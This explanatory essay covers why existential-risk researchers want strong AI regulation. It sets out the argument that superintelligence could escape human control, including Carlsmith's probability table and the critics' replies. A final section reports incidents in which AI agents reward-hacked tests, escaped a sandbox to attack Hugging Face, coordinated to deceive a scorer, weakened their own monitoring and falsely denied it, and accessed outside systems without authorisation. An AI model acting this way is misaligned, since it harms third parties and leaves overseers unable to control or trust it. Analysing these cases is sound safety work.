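# Why existential-risk researchers call for strong AI regulation

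## Who existential-risk researchers are and what they mean by catastrophe

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently end human control of the future. For about two decades, the people who studied it were mostly philosophers and a few computer scientists. Since 2023 it has become a public policy issue, and some researchers now ask governments for binding laws on AI development, up to an international ban on building systems that would outperform people at nearly everything. Existential-risk researchers work in universities, independent institutes, campaign groups and AI companies.

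### What makes a catastrophe existential

The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002) by how many people they affect and how badly. Their scope can be personal, local or global. Their intensity can be "endurable", meaning the victims recover or find ways to cope, or "terminal", meaning the danger kills them or cripples them for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are the dangers that are both global and terminal, which would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

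That definition also covers disasters that leave people alive. In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes extinction from unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but never rebuild civilization, and from unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but stays in a terrible form forever. When researchers discuss a dystopia caused by AI, they usually mean permanent disempowerment, in which people go on living but AI systems make the important decisions and nobody can take back control.

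A catastrophic risk, by contrast, is a risk of very large harm, such as a million deaths, from which humanity could still recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, would be deadlier than any event in recorded history. It would still be catastrophic rather than existential, because more than seven billion people would remain to rebuild. It would become existential only if it led to something worse, such as a breakdown of states from which industrial society never recovered. Bostrom puts the Black Death and both world wars in the catastrophic class too. He calls even the worst such events "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", which helps explain why some readers find the framework cold.

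Bostrom counts a repressive world government that could never fall as an existential catastrophe, even if it killed nobody. He considers a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years horrible but endurable, because it would not be permanent. This distinction is hard to apply, since people in the tenth year of such a regime could not know whether it would ever fall. Bostrom answers that risk is always a matter of the best estimate available at the time. He treats the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because there was concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have done so.

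The word "potential" is ambiguous. Bostrom had in mind a future in which humanity develops far beyond its present condition, so his list of existential disasters includes a permanent end to technological progress, for instance under a government that forbids it. A strict reading would make a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI a candidate for the list, though the best-known call for prohibition sets conditions for lifting it. An AI that replaced humanity might also count as intelligent life originating on Earth, which is surely not what most people who worry about extinction want the definition to allow. Philosophers have not settled these questions. Greaves surveys several of them in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, including whether to define the loss in terms of potential or expected value, which is the average worth of the possible futures, weighted by their likelihood.

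The debate about regulation doesn't require settling most questions about what counts as a catastrophe. Human extinction clearly counts. Permanent disempowerment is more contestable. If the AI systems in charge ruled kindly and people lived well, someone who cares only about welfare might not consider it a catastrophe, but someone who cares about self-government would consider it a total one.

### Frontier models, superintelligence and alignment

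A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in September 2026 that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Superintelligence is AI, conscious or not, that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion.

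Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. The problem arises because developers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. They let the system try things, score the results, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, but the score is only a stand-in for what they want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a program that developers trained to play a racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

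Developers train chatbots in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, warned in a speech reported by Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, that a system can learn to please its raters without "pursuing goals we intended".

The gap is only a curiosity in a racing game, but existential-risk researchers fear that in a superintelligent system it would lead to loss of control. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that matter.

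### Who holds the view, and where they part ways

Much of the view's public standing comes from three computer scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on AI. The university's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) recounts that he began speaking out about AI's dangers in earnest in 2023, after he left the private sector. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is the most cited computer scientist in the world. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Others who hold the view work at small nonprofits that do technical research, such as the Alignment Research Center, or at campaign groups that gather signatures and press governments to act. Still others work for the companies that build frontier models, and some of them run their employers'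 safety research.

Existential-risk researchers disagree about the odds of catastrophe, with published estimates running from about one in ten to near certainty. These estimates do not all refer to the same event. Scribner points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society.

They disagree at least as much about the remedy. Bengio, who directs the science at LawZero, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that he believes he has found a way to build a safe superintelligence. He would train a system that only predicts, has no aims of its own and is honest by construction. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He argues in an interview,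 *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during its development, and that American companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Other researchers want governments to ban superintelligence, at least for now.

Critics who focus on present harms think the damage AI already does should come first, and many of them doubt the extinction argument altogether. Brookings, an American think tank, took a mild form of this position in July 2025. It accepted that misalignment is a real problem but advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks, partly because it thought human-level AI was far off, which looks less likely now.

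### From a request for a pause to a warning of takeover

The public record begins with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The signatories also asked legislators for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. According to The Decoder, three researchers from Google's AI company DeepMind also signed.

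That letter, which called for a pause that did not happen, listed loss of control as only one of several concerns. Its list of questions began with propaganda, followed by the automation of jobs.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The sentence contains no law, deadline or probability, which probably explains how people who were building frontier models could sign alongside people who had just asked them to stop. The statement shows that a large part of the field's leadership took extinction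 seriously enough to say so in public, but it doesn't show what they thought should be done about it.

By 2025, part of the movement wanted a ban instead of a pause. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in 2023, was gathering signatures to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

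On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, though he did not call it a sham. He argued that his colleagues could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making that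 choice alone.

The episode was unusual because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was keeping his job, replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally put the chance above 10% within a decade. He believed the company was making an honest effort, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. All three statements appear in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The next day Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

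Sceptics attributed the statements to commercial motives. Talk of world-ending power makes a product sound impressive and may invite rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. That motive is real, but it doesn't explain these statements well. Coxon was leaving the industry, and an admission that the firm has no plan for its central safety problem is an odd thing to tell investors. The posts are good evidence of what well-placed staff believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true, because they contain almost no argument. VandeHei and Allen, who urged readers to take the posts seriously, conceded that warnings so vague are "impossible to validate or appraise".

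Christiano was more explicit two months later, when he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety that Hinton hosts in Toronto. He had led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened the lectures on 9 November 2026 by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to the transcript in Wells's *Driverless* (2026). In a takeover, he said, AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

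He used "high" to mean a roughly 50% chance if development continues as fast as possible, and somewhat less if governments intervene. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it. He said that even if nobody died, a takeover would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination", which amounts to permanent disempowerment.

In his most quoted remark, he said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Wells paraphrased this in a subtitle, writing that AI "will probably kill most of us". That does not follow, because the most likely of many possible causes can still have a probability well below one half.

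In September, VandeHei and Allen had reassured readers that nobody was describing AI as an imminent threat. Christiano saw "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months" and said that the field over the past few months had looked roughly as he would expect shortly before something very bad happened.

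## The argument that superintelligent AI would escape human control

The Anthropic researchers who spoke out in September 2026 gave the public a conclusion and almost none of the reasoning behind it. The reasoning is older than their company. Bostrom set out most of it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and later writers have tightened it, put numbers on it and adapted it to the way developers now train AI. They divide it up differently, but almost every version needs six premises:

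1. AI systems will outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals, meaning that they will make plans and carry them out.
3. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended.
4. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. A system with these abilities and reasons could defeat human resistance.
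6. People could not correct the mistake afterwards.

If all six are true, building such a system would by default end human control permanently. The system wouldn't have to be conscious or malicious. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compares it with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it, possibly with more intelligence than they had.

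### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The premises about goals rest on two ideas from Bostrom. Both depend on a distinction between final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else.

The orthogonality thesis is that a system of almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have any final goal. It counters the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make it better at losing, but would not make it try to win or to reduce poverty, even after it had learned what people mean by "good".

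The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Intelligence and decent goals might still tend to go together in practice, a point that Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. The thesis therefore removes one reason for assuming that an AI's goals would be good, without giving any reason to expect bad ones.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some instrumental goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations. Russell summarizes it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Building on earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, Bostrom lists five of these instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

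Carlsmith considers an advanced AI system that is imperfectly aligned, and whose misbehaviour comes partly from planning towards a bad objective with a good understanding of how power works. He says we should expect by default that such a system will sometimes seek power in ways its designers did not intend. Much of the philosophical criticism concerns the step from Bostrom's claim about what would help a system reach its goals to Carlsmith's prediction about what it will do.

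### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Nate Soares is its president. Their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the most uncompromising version of the argument. They hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

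Existential-risk researchers start from the fact that developers train frontier models instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can tell what a model's aims are by inspecting the billions of numbers inside it. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Soares, describes such systems as "grown" rather than "crafted" and discusses the "alien drives" that emerge from training.

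Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, but it produced humans who like sweet food and sex, and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception once they had the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a system trained to be helpful would similarly end up with a mix of drives that happened to produce helpful behaviour during training. Those drives would stop producing helpful behaviour when the system became powerful enough to satisfy them in other ways.

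Existential-risk researchers argue that few of the drives a superintelligent AI might develop would be best satisfied by a world full of thriving people. People also use resources that the system could put to other purposes, and they might build a rival superintelligence. The system would win any conflict with them, probably by means that nobody can now foresee. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to defeat them. The first real test of their methods would come with a system strong enough to do so, and if the methods failed, developers would get no second attempt.

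Yudkowsky and Soares differ from most other existential-risk researchers in treating every step of the argument as close to certain under present methods. The others accept much the same premises but think each of them might fail.

### Superhuman ability and self-improvement

Carlsmith's case for the first premise rests largely on the brain's physical limits. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run about ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at a few hundred metres a second, about a millionth of the speed of light in an optical cable. Speed isn't the same as intelligence, but these figures make it hard to believe that human ability is close to any natural ceiling.

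The more contested idea, that AI would improve itself at great speed, comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) traces the idea from Good through Bostrom to Yudkowsky and Soares, and suggests that this stage may already have arrived, since engineers can't explain exactly how their models produce answers. That is a poor reason, because a system can be opaque without improving itself.

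Carlsmith more carefully separates five things that people tend to lump together: very fast AI progress, progress that breaks with earlier trends, progress that leaves one group far ahead of the rest, progress driven by AI's contributions to AI research, and a single system repeatedly upgrading itself. Any of these could happen without the others. He adds that feedback loops can fade, so anyone who expects an intelligence explosion has to explain why this loop would not. Better AI may help design the next system, but building that system may also require more computing power, more data and experiments that can't be sped up.

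These doubts weaken the argument less than they seem to, because it doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith assumes none of the five. If capable AI systems spread gradually and came to run most of the world's science and industry while pursuing aims that nobody intended, people would be in a weak position even if no single system was far ahead of the others. A slow transition would, however, give people time to notice and correct mistakes.

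### Whether AI systems have wants

The British mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers used to think that software doesn't want anything, which is many people's first reaction. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released, he mainly argued that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) recounts how he came to take the danger more seriously. In it, he admits that he had avoided reading about the danger, partly because he feared that doing so would leave him with moral responsibilities he didn't want.

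Gowers sorts arguments into layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to everyone immediately, the next holds the standard replies, and so on upwards. He now places most of his own earlier objections at the bottom. He doesn't claim to have reached the top, and says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk.

His answer on wants is a definition. An AI wants something, in his sense, if it shows "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" that it has as a result of training. Feelings don't come into it. The blogger Kolen Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, compares this with saying that a cat scratching at a door wants to come in. We can check that claim by watching the cat, without knowing what it feels. Cheung writes Gowers's overall argument as a product of three probabilities:

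P(doom) = P(W) × P(K given W) × P(A given K and W)

Here W means that AI has wants at all, K that it wants to kill humans, and A that it has the means to do so. Gowers puts the probability of W at "basically 100%". He thinks an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to cheat on a cybersecurity test, put W beyond reasonable doubt.

The definition is sound but easy to satisfy. A chess program behaves as though it wants to win, and nobody is afraid of it. A sceptic can therefore accept that W is nearly certain without conceding much, and nearly all the uncertainty lies in K. K also needs to be read broadly, because the systems that worry Yudkowsky and Carlsmith would kill people as a means to something else or as a side effect, not for the sake of killing.

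Someone who accepts Gowers's definition can still doubt that developers will build systems with wide-ranging, long-term plans, but there is much less reason for this doubt now than in 2021, when Carlsmith thought that collections of specialised tools might do most of the work instead. Software that can carry out a plan unsupervised is worth a lot of money, and according to Cheung, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for that one test.

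### What training instils

The third premise depends on the gap between the score that developers use in training and what they want. The gap is real, but its size is disputed. The evolution analogy may exaggerate it because developers, unlike natural selection, have intentions and can inspect a model, test it in thousands of situations and retrain it when they dislike the result. Dog breeding is perhaps a closer comparison, and it has produced animals that are mostly safe around children.

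Carlsmith takes this objection seriously. Training selects strongly against any power-seeking that developers can see, and he thinks that might help a great deal. A system also doesn't have to be perfect. He calls a system fully aligned if it would behave as intended in every physically possible situation, and practically aligned if it does so in the situations it will actually meet. Practical alignment is a much lower standard, and it is the one that matters. A cleaning robot, for example, needs to do the cleaning and to stop and ask when something strange happens, but it doesn't need to share its owner's politics.

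Pessimists reply that training only acts on what developers can observe. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to be honest or only to avoid lies that developers would catch, and the test results would be the same in either case. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore includes a precondition, left implicit in Carlsmith's list, that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system with that knowledge could behave well during testing and then stop.

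Carlsmith calls such pretence "a fairly specific behavior". The system would have to care about what happens after its release, gain enough from release to make good behaviour worthwhile, and avoid detection by people looking for this kind of deception. A badly aligned system could also reach the public without deceiving anyone. Its developers may overestimate how well they can control it, or know that it has problems and release it anyway because it is profitable and a competitor is close behind. This seems to me the more ordinary danger, and it requires no unusual assumptions about AI.

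### From goals to power

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long objected that intelligence doesn't entail a desire for conquest. In 2018 he wrote that no law obliges intelligent agents to "turn into ruthless conquistadors", and he cited women as an advanced intelligence without this defect. On this view, ambition is a product of human evolution, which machines haven't undergone. Pinker returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

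Carlsmith replies that how much power people seek depends on how hard it is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A superintelligence might find many kinds of power as easy to get as the cheque. The appeal to evolution also does not rebut instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful whether or not anyone has an instinct for it.

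*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a better objection by distinguishing two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that power would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed. Goal Pursuit is the claim that agents will seek power. The first does not establish the second, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. Money would help with almost anything people might want to do, yet most people don't rob banks. The argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about everything else that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to gain power.

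In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses decision theory to formalize the idea that AI agents would seek power by default. He finds some truth in it but doubts that it predicts much, since we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know its goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which include the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. Their fourth premise therefore relies on their fifth, because the prediction becomes strong only when a system is close to gaining such power.

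Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and argues that the concept is too vague to have made any meaningful predictions. Arepo, who writes on the forum LessWrong and disclaims expertise, groups it with armchair forecasts that have a poor record. The criticism of vagueness is fair for phrases such as "a wide range of goals", but less so for Carlsmith's version, which states its conditions and which he presents as an empirical claim that could turn out false.

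Carlsmith also describes how the premise could fail. Training might leave a system with the habit of never considering plans that involve seizing power, much as most people never consider murder as a way of getting promoted. But the system would then have to perform what Carlsmith calls "a delicate dance", in which it understands that power would serve its bad objective and plans carefully towards that objective, yet passes over the most effective plans every time. These criticisms narrow the premise to the claim that a system with a bad long-term objective and an easy route to power will probably seize power, unless something else it cares about holds it back.

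### Whether it could win

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticizes the step from wanting power to getting it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), published two days after Coxon resigned, he told readers that they didn't need to worry about extinction by 2030. He accepts that AI poses many real risks, but objects that nobody shows how a motive and great intelligence would lead to everyone's death.

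Existential-risk researchers usually use a chess analogy to argue that a superintelligent AI could escape human control even if no one can say how. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which move will decide the game, because predicting that move takes more skill than a beginner has. The point is sound but limited, because chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. In the real world, even a clever plan may require a laboratory, a factory or a year of experiments. The argument is also very hard to check if no one can say how the AI would escape.

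Carlsmith grants much of this. He calls the move from seeking power to keeping it "non-trivial", and points out that beating the best individual humans is different from beating large organizations that have the best technology, including AI systems that work as intended. Computing power costs money, chip factories cost billions, and large projects are hard to hide. But an AI system could copy itself, coordinate closely with its copies, and hire, deceive or threaten people to do what it couldn't do alone.

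He also examines the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. He finds it suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. And chimpanzees had no say in how humans developed, whereas humans build AI.

Marcus's objection is strongest against predictions of human extinction by a fixed date. Permanent human disempowerment requires less, because many AI systems could collectively bring it about without any one of them ruling the world. They might largely achieve it by selling useful services.

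### Whether people could correct the mistake

Most technologies became safer through accidents. Carlsmith expects AI to produce "warning shots", early failures in which weaker systems lie, break out of a test environment or take resources without permission. People might respond with recalls, new laws or international bans. They have limited their use of technologies before. Accidents led the United States to build fewer nuclear power stations, and countries have so far refrained from cloning humans.

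He gives three reasons for not relying on this. First, a fix may remove the symptom without changing the objective. Second, more capable systems may produce fewer warnings even if they are no safer, because they can better predict what people will catch, and developers could mistake the lack of warnings for success. Third, some developers may continue despite knowing about the problem. He compares this to climate change, where emissions are still a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching consensus by the 1980s.

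The response to climate change has been slow and inadequate, but people can still improve it. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that there will be no second attempt with superintelligent AI holds only if people cannot recover from the first serious failure. That is more likely if AI capabilities jump within months, or if a system hides its aims until it can take control.

### Carlsmith's arithmetic

Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of the six premises in his own version of the argument, which covers the period up to 2070. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. The last column of the table shows what this result would be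 if one premise were certain and the other five probabilities stayed the same.

| Premise | His probability | Running product | Final figure if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
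| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The result is about 5%, but it changes considerably with the inputs. Someone who is now sure of the first two premises, which is easier in 2026 than it was in 2021, gets about 10% from the remaining four. Raising both of the 40% figures to 80% gives about 21%. Lowering the figure for the difficulty of building safe systems from 40% to 10% reduces the total to 1.3%. Putting all six at 95%, in the spirit of Yudkowsky and Soares, gives 74%.

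Carlsmith tried his own low and high probabilities for the premises and got overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without publishing a new probability for each premise.

### What multiplication can hide

Yudkowsky thinks that this method makes risks look too small, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so each extra premise pulls the total down. They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The fifth line of the table applies only if AI systems have already done damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas and people have failed to prevent it. A reader who pictures today's world while judging that line will choose too low a number. The total also leaves out catastrophes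 that happen in other ways. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit his premises.

Multiplying probabilities can also err in the other direction. Someone who has no idea whether a premise is true may write down 50%, and multiplying a few such guesses gives a number that looks like a finding. Using fewer premises doesn't solve this, because it hides the steps where the argument could fail. For example, Gowers's middle term, the chance that AI wants to kill us, combines all the disputed questions about training and power.

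Carlsmith checked his answer with a three-premise version, multiplying 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubted that this proved much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also worried that the story seemed "a very specific way things could go", since detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. His other worry was that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already shared his concern.

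### Where the disagreement lies

Carlsmith's estimate depends most on two premises, each of which he put at 40%. The first is that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to release, and the second is that failures will grow until people lose control altogether. If either were certain, his total would be two and a half times as high. Few of the critics discussed here base their case on AI never becoming very capable, and hardly anyone who accepts the other premises thinks permanent disempowerment would be fine.

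Informed people disagree about these two points because the available evidence comes from systems that humans can still control. Optimists see developers finding and fixing faults, and expect that to continue. Pessimists suspect that these fixes teach systems to hide faults, which would look like progress until a system was strong enough to stop hiding them. Better behaviour in tests is consistent with both views, so it can't settle the disagreement without an independent way to see what a system is aiming at.

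The pace of development matters to both premises. Someone who accepts most of the argument but thinks failures will worsen over twenty years can still expect engineers, courts and governments to catch up. There is much less reason to expect this if the same sequence happens within a year.

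## What the behaviour of AI systems shows so far

In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported many experiments and incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, running programs and using tools. Existential-risk researchers cite these cases in support of their premises. The cases are good evidence that training produces behaviour developers don't want, and that models will sometimes do harm to finish a task. They are much weaker evidence on whether AI systems would seek lasting power, and none of them involves a system that could overpower the people running it.

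### Cheating on ordinary tasks

The simplest evidence about unintended goals comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The racing program that circled for points was an early example. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes rates of reward hacking for 20 models across 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

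Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. These figures are rough, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance can't explain the 62-point gap between the lowest and highest rates.

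No company wants to sell an agent that deletes its customers' files, so these results support the premise that training doesn't reliably instil what developers intend. They also suggest that developers can reduce the problem, since Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of the later Opus 5.5. Optimists can fairly call this ordinary engineering progress, though pessimists would reply that Gray Swan can count only the cheating it knows how to recognise.

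One innocent explanation for cheating is that models misunderstand the rules. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, all but one model cheated, and 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Misunderstood or missing rules therefore probably explain much of the cheating. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and in four the warnings increased the tendency to cheat.

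Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated before seeing another agent do so, although that instruction is close to an invitation to cheat. The results for imitation are stronger evidence. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Companies increasingly run agents in large teams, so testing one agent alone may understate the problem.

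### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cheated by going outside their test environment. The company was running them on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, in an environment that was supposed to be offline. According to Faisal, the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the agents attacked to find answers to the test.

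The breach is the closest real event so far to what instrumental convergence predicts. Nobody had given the agents the goal of breaking into a company, but breaking in and coordinating with one another were both useful for a goal they already had. That goal was trivial, though, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents wanted to keep their access after the test.

OpenAI later published other cases. Fortune, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), put the total at 19 by mid-October. Later that month, the company described two in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring OpenAI uses to watch them. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reports that OpenAI suggested this might be harmless over-persistence, in which an agent keeps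 trying to get past an obstacle when it should stop and ask. The company admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave the models internet access. That makes the behaviour easier to excuse than the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the search, and found no other case as serious. Such incidents therefore look rare, although the search covered only one kind of misbehaviour and relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models.

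### Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real developer

The most closely studied incident happened in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and switched off the safeguards that usually block cyberattacks.

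AISI's first report on its cybertesting incident, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, says that an agent took action against real people or organizations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs.

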